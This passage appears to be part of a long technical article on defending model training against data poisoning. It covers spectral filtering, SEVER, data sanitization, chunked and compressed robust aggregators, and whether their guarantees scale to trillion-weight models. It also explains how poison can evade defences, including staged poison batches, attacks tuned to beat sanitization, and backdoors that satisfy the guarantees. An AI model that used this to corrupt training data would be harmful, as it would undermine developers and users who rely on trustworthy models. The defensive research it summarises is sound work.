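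Under bounded covariance, δ is of order √ε. In the previous section's example, 1% of the honest points lay at 10 and the rest at 0, and removing that 1% moves the mean by 0.1. Honest data with bounded covariance can also include a few extreme points that inflate the variance by themselves. The proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues counts these as poison, which is valid because they make up less than a fraction ε of the data and removing them moves the mean by less than √ε.

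Stability also requires a sample of order d/ε² for Gaussian data, which is 100 million points in the example, and of order (d/ε)·log d under bounded covariance, or roughly 10 million. With much less data, sampling noise alone makes the variance look too large. The largest variance of n honest Gaussian points is about (1 + √(d/n))², which is 1.02 for 100 million points in 10,000 dimensions but 4 for 10,000 points. With only 10,000 points, a filter with its threshold at 1.14 would mistake ordinary noise for an attack and keep deleting honest points. Anderson and Phillips fix this by adding a term of order √(d/n) to the threshold.

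The stability condition applies only to the honest points. The theorem assumes nothing about the poison except its share of the data, so the guarantee covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. But the trainer cannot check stability directly, because that would require knowing which points are honest.

### Why the filter removes more poison than honest data

The filter will sometimes delete clean points, which does little harm as long as it deletes at least as many poisoned ones. Whether it meets this condition depends on how step 5 chooses the "most extreme" points.

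If the honest data are Gaussian, the trainer knows how many honest points to expect beyond any distance. The 2017 algorithm looks for a distance beyond which the data contain at least four times as many points as its upper limit for honest data, then removes every point beyond it, so at most about a quarter of the removed points can be honest. Such a distance must exist whenever the variance is too large, because the variance depends only on how many points lie beyond each distance. Without an excess of points at some distance, the variance could not be much above 1.

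Under bounded covariance the trainer has no such expected count, and Diakonikolas and colleagues choose the cutoff at random. Let a be the largest distance from μ to any point, measured along v. The algorithm draws a random number Z between 0 and 1, where the probability that Z is below z is z². It removes every point whose distance from μ along v is at least Z·a. A point at distance g is removed if Z is at most g/a, which happens with probability (g/a)².

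The probability of removing a point is thus proportional to its squared distance from μ, which is also the point's contribution to the variance along v. So the expected numbers of poisoned and honest points removed are in the same ratio as their contributions to the variance. In the example, the poison contributes 98 of the 100 units of variance along u, so on average 98% of the removed points are poison. In 99.5% of draws, the cutoff falls more than 7 units from μ, and the filter removes all of the poison and no honest points. In the remaining draws, the cutoff is lower and the filter also removes some honest points.

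If the honest variance is at most 1 and the filter continues only while λ is above 9, the proof shows that the honest points contribute at most a quarter of the variance for small enough ε. The threshold can't be close to 1 with this rule, because if λ were 2, the honest points would account for about half of the variance and the filter would delete as many honest points as poisoned ones.

A variant that Diakonikolas and Kane describe works when λ is closer to 1 and needs only stability. It considers only the fraction ε of points farthest out along v and removes each with probability proportional to its squared distance. For Gaussian data at ε = 1%, the most extreme 1% of honest points contribute less than 0.1 to the variance. If λ is 2, the poison contributes about 1, so even in the worst case more than 90% of the points the filter removes are poison.

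Each pass removes at least as much poison as honest data on average, but a run of bad luck over many passes could still remove too many honest points. To bound this risk, let D be the number of honest points missing from the data plus the number of poisoned points still in it. Under strong contamination, D is at most 2εn at the start, because the adversary has deleted at most εn honest points and added at most εn poisoned ones. Removing a poisoned point lowers D by one and removing an honest point raises it by one, so D does not rise on average. Since D also cannot go below zero, it has at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching three times its starting value. With probability at least two thirds, then, D never exceeds 6εn, which is 6 million points in the example, and stability at the rate 6ε guarantees that the final average is accurate.

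The trainer can lower the one-in-three chance of failure. The filter can't have lost more honest points than the total number it discarded, so a trainer who knows ε can spot a suspiciously large total and rerun the filter with new random numbers. Deciding separately for each point whether to remove it, instead of using one cutoff for all, makes the probability of failure exponentially small in εn. Another version avoids randomness by giving each point a weight and gradually reducing the weights. Diakonikolas and Kane nevertheless suggest that the single random cutoff may be best in practice. It usually removes many points at once, and because D stays level or falls on average, the risk of unusually bad results comes with a chance of unusually good ones.

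### Running time

Each pass of the filter needs the direction of largest variance. Computing the full covariance matrix Σ from 100 million points in 10,000 dimensions takes about 10¹⁶ multiplications, but the filter can avoid this with the power method. It starts with a random vector w and repeatedly replaces it with Σw, which it can compute directly from the data points in about 2 × n × d multiplications, or 2 trillion. Each step multiplies the part of w along any eigenvector by the variance in that direction. In the example, a random vector has about a hundredth of its length along u, and each step multiplies that part by 100 and leaves the rest almost unchanged. After three steps, the part along u is about 10,000 times as long as the rest. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that a rough approximation to the top direction is enough, so each pass takes time nearly proportional to the size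 of the data. At the trillion dimensions of a large model's gradients, even storing the points becomes a problem, which a later section takes up.

The number of passes is harder to bound. Hopkins and colleagues put it at order 1/ε, or about 100 in the example, reasoning that each pass removes at least as much poison as honest data. That argument limits the total number of points removed but not the number of passes, since a pass might remove only a few points. In a million dimensions, where honest points lie 1,000 from the centre, an adversary could exploit this by dividing the 1% of poison into 5,000 groups, each along its own direction. Each group would add 0.000002 × 1,000² = 2 to the variance along its direction, enough to trigger a filter with a threshold of 2. If the groups differ slightly in size, each pass removes only one, so the filter needs about 5,000 passes. The 2017 proof allows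 for this, because its limit on the number of passes is slightly more than proportional to d.

In 2019, Dong, Hopkins and Li proposed a remedy called quantum entropy scoring, which Anderson and Phillips describe in detail. It uses every direction, not only the top one, and gives each a weight that rises exponentially with its variance. Each point's score is its squared distance from the mean, summed over all directions with these weights. The 5,000 groups would all score highly at once.

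The 2016 work that introduced the filter also included a second method, which searches for weights on the points that make the variance small in every direction. It has much the same guarantees and needs only stability. However, it relies on the ellipsoid algorithm, a general optimisation method that runs in polynomial time but is very slow in practice. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, later researchers have used the filter much more.

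### How the filter performs in experiments

The proofs leave constant factors unspecified, so only experiments can show how much contamination the filter withstands in practice. Diakonikolas and colleagues first found that a direct implementation of the 2016 algorithm often removed no poison, because its cutoffs were far too cautious. They then measured distances along v from the median instead of the mean, which the poison has already shifted, and adjusted the cutoff automatically until the filter discarded between half and one and a half times the expected amount of poison. This adjustment requires the trainer to know roughly what ε is, and the theorems don't cover it.

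The mean estimation experiments ran on a laptop and used Gaussian data in 100 to 400 dimensions, with 10% poison and 1,000 points per dimension. The honest points had a mean of 1 in every coordinate. In half of the poison, every coordinate was 0 or 1 at random. In the other half, every coordinate was 0 except the first, which was 0 or 12, and the second, which was −2 or 0. In 400 dimensions, the honest points are about 20 away from the true mean, the first half of the poison is about 14 away, and the second half is between 20 and 23 away, so a distance check can remove little of the poison. The poison moves the plain average about 0.8 away from the true mean in 100 dimensions and 1.5 away in 400.

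The experiments compared the filter with the plain average, a distance check, the geometric median, the algorithm of Lai, Rao and Vempala, and RANSAC, which fits an estimate to many small random samples and keeps the one that agrees with the most data. The algorithm of Lai, Rao and Vempala sorts the directions by variance, uses the plain average in the half with the smallest variance, where bad points can do little harm, and repeats the process on the other half. Each method was judged by its excess error, which is its error minus the error of the average of the honest points alone. The excess error of the plain average, the distance check, the geometric median and RANSAC grew with the dimension, while the filter's stayed close to zero at every dimension tested. The algorithm of Lai, Rao and Vempala came second, so close to the filter that showing the difference took a separate plot with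 a scale about ten times finer.

The second experiment estimated the covariance matrix in 10 to 100 dimensions with 5% poison. In one version, the honest data had variance 1 in every direction and the adversary placed every poisoned point exactly at the centre. A check for faraway points cannot catch this poison, which lowers the variance by 5% in every direction, so the total error again grows as ε√d. The filter detects it by looking at products of coordinates rather than single coordinates. In 100 dimensions, the squared length of an honest point is about 100, with a standard deviation of 14, so a poisoned point, whose squared length is zero, is seven standard deviations below the average. In the other version, one direction had a much larger variance than the rest (11 according to the paper's main text, 101 according to its appendix). In both versions, the filter's excess error in high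 dimensions was about 0.0001, while the algorithm of Lai, Rao and Vempala had an excess error between 0.1 and 2.

The figure of 0.0001 is the filter's extra error compared with a trainer who knew which points were poison, not its total error. Memory limits kept the sample to 200 points per dimension, so in 100 dimensions even that trainer, using only the honest points, would miss the true covariance by about 0.7.

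Both experiments tested fixed types of poison chosen in advance to be difficult. Nobody adapted the poison to the filter's cutoff or deleted honest points, as an adversary under strong contamination would. The results show that the filter's guarantee against growing error holds in practice, but they don't show how large its error would be against the best possible attack.

Anderson and Phillips later compared a wider range of methods, including cases with fewer points than dimensions. With the extra term in the threshold, several robust methods came close to the error of the average of the honest points, even on small samples, and quantum entropy scoring was the most consistent. This held only while the honest data were reasonably close to Gaussian. They also found that deleting honest points caused an error that none of the methods could easily avoid.

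Diakonikolas and colleagues also tested the filter on real genetic data. An earlier study by Novembre and colleagues had plotted 1,387 Europeans along the two directions in which their genetic data varied most. The plot looked like a map of Europe, with people from the same country close together. The 2017 experiment took a 20-dimensional version of these data and added about 154 artificial points, which made up 10% of the new total. The map disappeared, and a distance check did not bring it back. The filter recovered most of it. Of the six other methods tested, only the algorithm of Lai, Rao and Vempala also produced a recognisable map, which was somewhat more distorted. The researchers judged these results by eye because nobody knows the true covariance of the genetic data.

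The filter also removed some real people, mostly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset came from Turkey. They differed from the majority in a consistent direction, and the filter cannot tell a small, unusual group of honest points from a small group of poisoned ones.

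## How does SEVER protect the training of a whole model?

The spectral filter estimates a single mean, but training a model requires a new estimate at every step, because each step changes the weights and therefore every example's gradient. A trainer who expects poisoned data can run a robust estimator at each step, or can train on the contaminated data as usual and then search for the poison. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm, SEVER, that takes the second approach.

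### Robust gradients at every step

Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, modified gradient descent. Their algorithm looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over the honest distribution, where the loss measures how badly the model does on an example. At each step, it estimates the gradient of the loss with the method of Lai, Rao and Vempala instead of the plain average.

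Every estimate is slightly wrong, so one might expect the errors to pile up over thousands of steps. Prasad and colleagues prove that they don't if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction at no less than some fixed rate, like a bowl. Each step then multiplies the distance to the best weights by some factor κ below 1. If the error in the gradient adds at most β per step, the distance after t steps is at most

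κᵗ · (distance at the start) + β/(1 − κ)

The last term is the sum β + κβ + κ²β + …, because each step's error shrinks by a factor of κ at every later step. With κ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the final error is at most 1, ten times the error of a single step, however long training lasts. With unlimited data, β is of order √(ε log d) times the spread of the honest gradients. The log d factor comes from the method of Lai, Rao and Vempala.

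The proof also limits the contamination rate. In linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs, the gradient for an example is the prediction error times the inputs. Far from the best weights, the prediction errors are large, so the honest gradients scatter widely and the robust estimate gets worse. If its error exceeds the gradient itself, a step may lead away from the best weights. To rule this out, ε must be below a constant times

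(smallest variance of the inputs / largest variance of the inputs)² / log d

If the inputs vary ten times as much in one direction as in another, the tolerable contamination rate falls by a factor of 100. In the experiments, too, the weights stayed where they started once the contamination rate was high enough.

At 10% contamination, the method's error in linear regression stayed near 0.1 in every dimension tested, while its competitors' errors grew with the dimension. However, a distance check would have caught the poison in that test. The poisoned inputs had d times the standard deviation of the honest ones, where d is the dimension, so in 100 dimensions a poisoned input lay about 1,000 from the centre and an honest one about 10. Another experiment reconstructed photographs of faces after covering up to 28% of the pixels with blocks. The root-mean-square error was 0.09, against 0.13 for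 the best competitor and 0.05 for the best possible reconstruction, but the model had only 20 weights.

The main drawback of making a robust estimate at every training step is that each estimate has to process the whole dataset. Large-scale training normally uses stochastic gradient descent, which reads only one example or a small batch per step. Diakonikolas and colleagues also considered making a robust estimate at every step, and found that if they kept the cleaned dataset from one step to the next, the filter rarely removed anything more. SEVER therefore runs the filter only when training has settled.

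### Training first, filtering afterwards

A spam filter makes a convenient example. Each email is a list x of word counts with a label y, which is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The model has one weight per word and gives the email a score, w·x, the sum of the word counts times their weights. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier of this kind that uses the hinge loss,

max{0, 1 − y(w·x)}

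The loss is zero if the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The gradient for one email is −y·x if its loss is above zero, and zero otherwise, so an email with zero loss has no effect on the weights. Suppose a legitimate email contains "invoice" twice and "meeting" once, and the model gives it a score of 0.4. Its loss is 1.4 and its gradient is 2 for "invoice" and 1 for "meeting", so it pushes both weights down, "invoice" twice as much.

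SEVER works with any standard training method, which it treats as a black box:

1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained weights.
3. Subtract the average gradient from each one, and arrange the results as the rows of a matrix G, with one row per example and one column per weight.
4. Find the top right singular vector of G. This is the unit vector v for which the squared projections of the rows onto v have the largest sum. Since the rows average to zero, v is the direction in which the gradients have the largest variance.
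5. Give each example a score, the square of its row's projection onto v.
6. If the average score is below a threshold, output the weights and stop. Otherwise, draw a random number between zero and the highest score, remove every example that scores at least that much, and return to step 1.

Step 6 uses the same random cutoff as the spectral filter, but stated in squared distances. The published pseudocode compares the sum of the scores with a multiple of σ. This seems to be a misprint, because the proof uses the average score and a threshold of order σ². If the model is only an estimate w of a mean and the loss is half the squared distance from w to each data point, the gradient for a point x is w − x, and SEVER becomes the spectral filter.

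SEVER checks gradients instead of the raw data because an example can influence the weights only through its gradient. An email full of rare words may lie far from all the others and still have a gradient of zero.

### Why harmful poison shows up at the trained weights

Ordinary training settles where the average gradient over all the data is zero, so the summed gradients of the poisoned and honest examples cancel. If the honest examples' average gradient is also zero there, the weights are a stationary point for the honest data alone. Otherwise, the poison's average gradient must point the opposite way and be (1 − ε)/ε times as long, because the poison makes up only a fraction ε of the data. At 1% contamination, it is 99 times as long.

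The two averages are therefore L/ε apart. By the variance formula in the previous section, this gap alone contributes (1 − ε)L²/ε to the variance along the line between them. If SEVER stops because no direction has a variance above λ, then

L ≤ √( ελ / (1 − ε) )

The proof uses a threshold of about 12σ², where σ² is the largest variance of the honest gradients in any direction. At 1% contamination, L is then at most 0.35σ, regardless of the number of weights in the model. This calculation assumes that neither the adversary nor the filter removed any honest points. Allowing for such removals adds another error of the same order.

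### What the theorem guarantees

The formal result covers strong contamination. It requires a set of good examples, making up at least 1 − ε of the data, that meets two conditions at every setting of the weights the learner might reach:

- The gradients of the good examples have variance at most σ² in every direction.
- Their average gradient is within σ√ε of the average over the honest distribution.

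The first condition is that the gradients, rather than the data points, have bounded covariance. The second holds with enough data, but the amount needed grows with the number of weights, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

Under these conditions, with probability at least 90%, SEVER's output is an approximate critical point of the average loss on the honest distribution. At an exact critical point, no small change in the weights lowers the loss to first order. At SEVER's output, the loss may still fall in some direction, but at a rate of at most γ plus a term of order σ√ε, where γ measures how far the training method stopped short of a critical point on its own data. The bound does not depend on the number of weights d.

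Retraining changes every gradient, so an example's score can differ completely from one round to the next. The argument that the filter removes at least as much poison as honest data on average still works, because the variance condition holds at all weights. The proof shows that, with probability at least 90%, SEVER discards at most a fraction 11ε of the data. It also requires at least two thirds of the data to remain throughout, so the published proof only covers contamination rates up to about 3%, though a tighter argument might raise that limit.

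How useful a critical point is depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, every critical point is a global minimum. With weights confined to a ball of radius r, a remaining slope of order σ√ε can then cost at most order r·σ√ε in loss. If the loss is strongly convex and its slope changes by at least ξ per unit of distance, the slope must reach zero within a distance of order σ√ε/ξ. The excess loss is then at most of order

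εσ²/ξ

which is proportional to ε instead of √ε. With σ = ξ = 1 and 1% poison, the weights are off by an amount of order 0.1, but the loss by only about 0.01, up to a constant factor.

For linear regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues obtain a bound of this kind by running SEVER repeatedly. A poor model's gradients scatter widely, so poisoned data can do more harm. Each run narrows the region that can contain the best weights, and the gradients scatter less within a smaller region.

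The guarantee for a spam filter is much weaker, because the hinge loss is convex but not strongly convex. The proof limits the weights to a length of ε^(−1/4) and bounds the excess loss by order ε^(1/4), or about 0.32 at 1% contamination if the unknown constant is ignored. A filter with all-zero weights has a loss of exactly 1, so even without the constant the theorem guarantees little at that rate, and the experiments matter more here than the theory.

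For neural networks, whose loss is not convex, the theorem still holds but guarantees only a critical point, and some critical points are bad models. It also doesn't rule out backdoors, which are learned behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. If honest data never contain the trigger, a model with a backdoor can have exactly the same average loss and slope on honest data as a clean model, so both can satisfy the theorem's guarantee.

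*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) treats the link between gradients and losses more generally. It shows that if two distributions are close in total variation and both have gradients with bounded covariance at all weights, the best weights for one are nearly as good for the other. According to the same passage, estimating gradients robustly does not necessarily lead to the best possible error in regression.

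### Why removing unusual examples fails

The common defence against poisoning is data sanitization, which removes the most unusual-looking examples and trains on the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five versions on linear classifiers. The first removed the examples farthest from the centre of their class, and the second measured that distance only along the line joining the two class centres. The third removed the examples with the highest loss under a model trained on all the data. The fourth removed examples far from their nearest neighbours, and the fifth removed examples far from the few directions that capture most of the variation in the data.

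Each defence discarded 5% of each class, which was more than the adversary had added, since the poison amounted to at most 3% of the honest data. Even so, 3% poison raised the error of a spam filter trained on emails from the energy company Enron from 3% to 24%. The error of a model that classified IMDB film reviews as favourable or unfavourable rose from 12% to 29%. One of the attacks raised the Enron error to 13% with only 1% poison. Older attacks, which were not adapted to any defence, all failed, so a defence that stops known attacks may offer little protection against a new one.

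Removing examples with high loss fails because the defender has to measure the loss with a model that has already learned from the poison. If the poison has moved the weights, the model fits it well, and the clean examples that contradict it have the high losses. Distance to the class centre fails because in thousands of dimensions even clean examples are far from the centre. Distance to the nearest neighbours fails when several poisoned examples resemble each other. Koh and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights meant to limit the influence of single examples, can make matters worse. The model still fits the clean majority, but it can no longer fit the poison separately, so the poison shifts its predictions on everything else.

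The damage depended heavily on the dataset. The same kind of attack had no appreciable effect on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7 with up to 3% poisoned data. Those two classes are easy to separate, and the dataset has 13,007 examples for 784 features. By contrast, the Enron data have more features than emails, and the IMDB data have 89,527 features for 25,000 reviews.

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), an earlier study by the same group, found that even on the easy digits dataset, an adversary who added a higher share of poison, 30%, could raise the error to 40%. It also gives an error bound of 7% for a defence that knows the true centres of the classes and need not estimate them from contaminated data. The difference came entirely from the adversary's ability to corrupt the rule meant to remove the poison.

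### Experiments with SEVER

Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version of SEVER in their experiments than in their theorem. Each round, it removes the highest-scoring examples, a fixed fraction of the data, and it runs for a fixed number of rounds, so the trainer must know ε approximately. In these experiments, the adversary only added poison and did not delete honest examples.

The competing defences worked the same way but scored examples differently, by distance from the mean, by loss, or by the length of the gradient, with or without the average subtracted. The experiments also included RANSAC. The comparison with the centred gradient's length is especially informative because that defence uses the same information as SEVER except for the direction v.

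In the regression experiment, the model had to predict how strongly drug compounds act on a protein, using 3,084 training examples from a compound database with 410 features each. The researchers designed the poison to make the model predict zero for everything. With 10% poison, SEVER's average squared error on clean test data was 1.42, against 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences and 1.23 for a model trained without poison. The error was therefore 0.19 above the clean level with SEVER and 0.28 above it with the best competitor, so the gain over a well-chosen simple defence was modest on this dataset.

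Most of the competing defences did worse than no defence. They gave the poison ordinary scores and removed mainly clean examples, which raised the poison's share of the remaining data. SEVER gave the poison scores far out in the tail, clearly separate from those of the clean data.

The spam experiment used 4,137 training emails and 1,035 test emails from Enron, with 5,116 features. The researchers generated the poison with the methods of Koh and colleagues, using 96 different settings, and reported each defence's worst result. A poison rate of 1% means about 41 planted emails. SEVER's worst error was 7.34%, or 76 misclassified test emails, compared with about 30 for a model trained on clean data. The other defences had worst errors between 13.43% and 20.48%, or 139 to 212 emails. No single setting defeated all the other defences, but a trainer doesn't know in advance which attack to prepare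 for.

SEVER prevented most of the damage, but 41 emails still more than doubled the error. The attacks were designed to get past other defences. The researchers picked the settings that worked best against SEVER but did not optimise the poisoned data against SEVER's own score, so a determined adversary could probably do more damage.

### Poison that appears only after other poison is gone

At 3% poison, SEVER's worst error on the Enron data rose to 13.53%. Diakonikolas and colleagues examined 48 attacks and found that the error was at most 7% on 42 of them and much higher on the other six. In those six, SEVER removed part of the poison in two rounds but missed the rest.

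The cause is the hinge loss. If the model already assigns a poisoned email its false label, the email's gradient is zero, so SEVER cannot distinguish it from the many honest emails that the model also classifies correctly. Suppose the adversary plants two batches of legitimate-looking emails labeled "spam", both containing the word "invoice". If one batch raises the weight of "invoice" far enough, the other batch gets a high spam score, so its loss is zero and it has no effect on the weights. SEVER removes the first batch. After retraining, the weight of "invoice" falls, the model no longer classifies the remaining batch as spam, and those emails now have large gradients. They start to move the weights back in the adversary's direction, but the next round of filtering can now detect them.

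With a third round, the error on all six attacks fell to 7.4% or less, but the researchers chose the third round after seeing the test errors and the scores of the poison, which a real trainer would not have. A fixed number of rounds also ends with a newly trained model whose gradients nobody has checked. The version in the theorem instead continues until the average score falls below the threshold, but the trainer must know σ to set that threshold.

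### Limits of the method

The theorem's error grows with √ε, so halving it requires cutting the poison to a quarter. Diakonikolas and colleagues would like an error proportional to ε, but existing estimators that improve on √ε either assume a specific distribution, such as a Gaussian, or need a lot of computation. Gradients are unlikely to be Gaussian. The spam filter's gradients, for instance, are exactly zero for every email it classifies correctly by a large enough margin.

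The method also relies on the honest gradients having a small variance in every direction. Real data often have a very large variance in a few directions and a small one in many others. Suppose the honest variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in all the others. The theorem then requires σ = 10, and the bound on L at 1% contamination rises from 0.35 to 3.5 in every direction. Poison in a low-variance direction can do ten times the damage and still stay below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the filter would keep deleting honest examples along the high-variance direction. The simplified version has a similar weakness, since it always removes the top scorers along v, even if v reflects only honest variation.

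As one remedy, Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest first transforming the inputs with a neural network trained to produce nearly independent features. That network could also learn from poisoned data, so they propose training it on data known to be clean, in the hope that the features carry over to the contaminated data. They did not test this idea. All their experiments used linear models, the largest with 5,116 weights.

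## Do the guarantees survive in models with billions of parameters?

Cursor built Composer 2 on a model with 1.04 trillion weights, about 200 million times as many as the largest model in the SEVER experiments. SEVER's error bound does not grow with the number of weights. But it holds only if the trainer has enough honest data and can find the direction in which the gradients vary most, and both conditions are harder to meet in larger models.

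### How much honest data the filter needs

Even without an adversary, the average of n gradients misses the true mean. Its expected squared error is the sum of the variances along all d perpendicular directions, divided by n. If σ² is the largest variance in any direction, the effective rank of the gradients is

r = (sum of the variances along all d directions) / σ²

and the typical sampling error is σ√(r/n). The effective rank equals d if the gradients vary equally in every direction, and is close to 1 if nearly all the variation lies along one line. With a fraction ε of poison, the best error to hope for under bounded covariance is, up to constant factors,

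σ√(r/n) + σ√ε

*Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2020) proved that the spectral filter comes close to this rate. Earlier analyses of the filter had given it a much larger sampling error. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) has a bound of the same form with the number of dimensions in place of r, but finds that the effective rank is the quantity that matters for Gaussian data.

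The poison causes more error than the sampling if r is smaller than εn, which is the number of poisoned points. Suppose a training round contains a million interactions and 1% of them are poisoned, so that the poison term is 0.1σ. For a model with 1.04 trillion weights, the sampling term depends enormously on how quickly the variances fall off from the largest to the smallest:

| Variance along the k-th direction, compared with the largest | Effective rank r | Sampling error |
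|---|---|---|
| Equal in every direction | 1.04 trillion | 1,020σ |
| 1/√k | 2 million | 1.4σ |
| 1/k | 28 | 0.005σ |

It is uncertain which row comes closest to a real language model. The first row is implausible, because the gradient for each layer is built from that layer's inputs, which are strongly correlated. But r also depends on the sum of billions of tiny variances, which are hard to measure. The obvious way to estimate r is to divide the total variance of a batch of gradients by their largest variance. With n gradients, this ratio cannot exceed n − 1, because n points vary in at most n − 1 perpendicular directions. A batch of 1,000 gradients would therefore give an estimate below 1,000 even if the true effective rank were a billion.

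If r is much larger than n, the adversary can also shift the average further without detection. Suppose the variance is σ² in every direction and there are 100 times as many directions as gradients. By chance alone, the honest gradients' largest variance in any direction will be about (1 + √100)² = 121 times σ². The filter's threshold has to be above that, so 1% poison can shift the average by 1.1σ undetected, instead of about 0.1σ. The sampling error in a single step is larger, at 10σ, but its direction changes with every batch. The poison can push the same way each time, so its total effect overtakes that of the noise after about 80 steps of equal size.

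The formula with r also assumes that the trainer fixed the weights before the data arrived. SEVER trains repeatedly on the same data, so its weights depend on the sample, and its theorem assumes that the honest gradients behave well at every setting of the weights. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves bounds of this kind for federated learning, in which many machines, called clients, each compute a model update on their own data and send it to a central server. The sampling term in these bounds grows at least with the square root of the number of weights divided by the number of clients, regardless of the effective rank.

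A trainer who collects a fresh batch for every step avoids this requirement. Cursor's loop partly does this, because each round's data came from users of the version that the round updates. But if the trainer takes several steps on one round's data, only the first step uses weights that do not depend on those data.

### Filtering in chunks

For a model with d weights, the covariance matrix of the gradients has d² entries. A small image classifier with 262,144 weights has a matrix of 69 billion entries, which takes up 275 gigabytes at four bytes each. With 1.04 trillion weights, the matrix has about 10²⁴ entries. The power method avoids building this matrix, but it has to go through all the gradients several times. At two bytes per number, one gradient of the trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes, and the gradients for a million interactions take up 2 exabytes.

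Zhu and colleagues made the filter practical to run by splitting each layer's weights into chunks of 1,000 and filtering each chunk separately. They trained small image classifiers with 100 clients, 20 of them hostile. The filter and a related method withstood all the attacks they chose, while every older method in the comparison failed against at least one.

A filter that works chunk by chunk never examines directions that run across several chunks. If the poison can shift the average by √ε·σ within each of K chunks, Pythagoras' theorem gives a total shift of

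√K · √ε · σ

The classifier with 262,144 weights has about 262 chunks of 1,000, so the worst-case error is 16 times as large as for a filter that looks at whole gradients. For BERT, a language model with 134 million weights, the factor is 366. For a model with 1.04 trillion weights it is about 32,000, which turns an error of 0.1σ at 1% contamination into 3,200σ. Zhu and colleagues mention a √K penalty, but they describe it as an increase in the number of examples the trainer needs, and extra examples can't remove an error that comes from poison.

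This worst case requires the honest gradients to vary by about σ in every chunk. The largest variance in each chunk, summed over all chunks, is at most the total variance, rσ², so the penalty is at most √r when r is smaller than K. If r were 28, as in the last row of the table, chunking would multiply the error by at most about 5. The unknown effective rank therefore determines how much chunking can increase the error, as well as how much data the trainer needs.

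Chunking is dangerous in the small models that researchers have tested. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) presents an attack designed for chunked filters and proves that its total effect grows with √(εd). When 20% of the vectors were hostile, the accuracy of several models fell from over 80% to below 10%. Earlier attacks in the same set-up had lowered it by less than 5%.

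Choudhary and colleagues argue that the obstacle is fundamental. They show that, for some kinds of input, any fast aggregator with a dimension-free error would also provide a fast way to approximate the direction of largest variance, and they know of no exact method that takes less than order d³ steps. This seems too pessimistic when there are few gradients, because the direction is then a weighted sum of the centred gradients, and the trainer can find the coefficients from an n × n table of their inner products. With 100 clients and 262,144 model weights, the table takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, which a graphics processor does in well under a second, so computing time alone did not force the experiments to use chunks. The computation becomes impractical when both numbers are large, since a million gradients with a trillion entries each would take 10²⁴ multiplications.

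### RandEigen

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, avoid chunks by compressing whole gradients. "Byzantine" is the usual word in this field for participants who may send anything at all, and a robust aggregator is a rule that replaces the plain average of gradients with a robust estimate of their mean. Their aggregator, RandEigen, works as follows:

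1. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix that reduces its d numbers to about 100 times the natural logarithm of d. This almost preserves the distances between gradients, a result known as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.
2. Use the power method to find the direction of largest variance among the compressed gradients.
3. Remove each gradient with a probability proportional to its distance from the mean along that direction, so that the farthest one always goes.
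4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the largest variance stops changing, until only a fraction 1 − 5ε of the gradients remains, or until 2εn passes are over.
5. Average the original gradients of the points that remain.

The trainer has to supply ε to RandEigen but doesn't need to know σ, because the algorithm has no variance threshold. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the data, up to logarithmic factors. Lee and colleagues call it the first aggregator to combine this speed with a strong error bound. However, Zhu and colleagues had already pointed to near-linear-time methods from 2019, including quantum entropy scoring.

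Compression could also avoid the storage problem. For 1.04 trillion weights, the compressed gradient has about 2,800 entries. A trainer could compute each interaction's gradient in turn, compress it, and discard the original. The compressed gradients of a million interactions would fit in about 11 gigabytes. After filtering them, the trainer would compute the full average gradient again for the remaining interactions only. The compression would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ multiplications per interaction, which is a lot of computation but possible.

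#### A weak theorem

The theorem behind RandEigen covers contamination rates up to 1/12 and limits the expected error to

√20 · (2/ε + 2) · σ_S

where σ_S² is the largest variance, in any direction, of the honest gradients in the batch. At ε = 1%, this is about 900σ_S, compared with 0.1σ for the √ε rate. The bound even gets worse as the poison gets rarer. Lee and colleagues describe it as near-optimal because they treat ε as a fixed constant and look only at how the error depends on d. The corresponding bound for the geometric median is √(εd)·σ. Ignoring constant factors, that is smaller than 900σ for any model with fewer than about 80 million weights.

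The bound also gives little information about the effect of sample size, because it compares RandEigen's output with the honest gradients in the batch, not with the population they came from. If the effective rank is much larger than the batch size, sampling noise inflates σ_S. With 20 gradients that vary equally in all 134 million of BERT's directions, σ_S would be about 2,600σ.

Lee and colleagues report that real gradients met their assumptions in every run. But any finite set of vectors satisfies their main assumption, a version of the stability condition from the spectral filter's proof. At the highest contamination rate the theorem allows, the condition requires that removing 5/12 of the honest points move their average by no more than 4.5 standard deviations in any direction. Removing that many points can never move it by more than one standard deviation, so the check doesn't show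 whether gradients in neural networks are well behaved.

#### Better results in experiments

RandEigen did far better in tests than its theorem guarantees. The tests covered classifiers with 262,144 weights, trained on images of digits and clothes with 100 clients, and BERT, fine-tuned with 20 clients to recognise positive and negative film reviews. Against the attack of Choudhary and colleagues at 20% contamination, the digit classifier reached 93.4% accuracy with RandEigen and 9.8%, no better than guessing, with the chunked filter. BERT reached 92.7% with RandEigen and 43.7% with the chunked filter. Combining the clients' updates for the digit classifier took about 2.5 seconds per training step with RandEigen and about 37 seconds with the chunked filter. Without any attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

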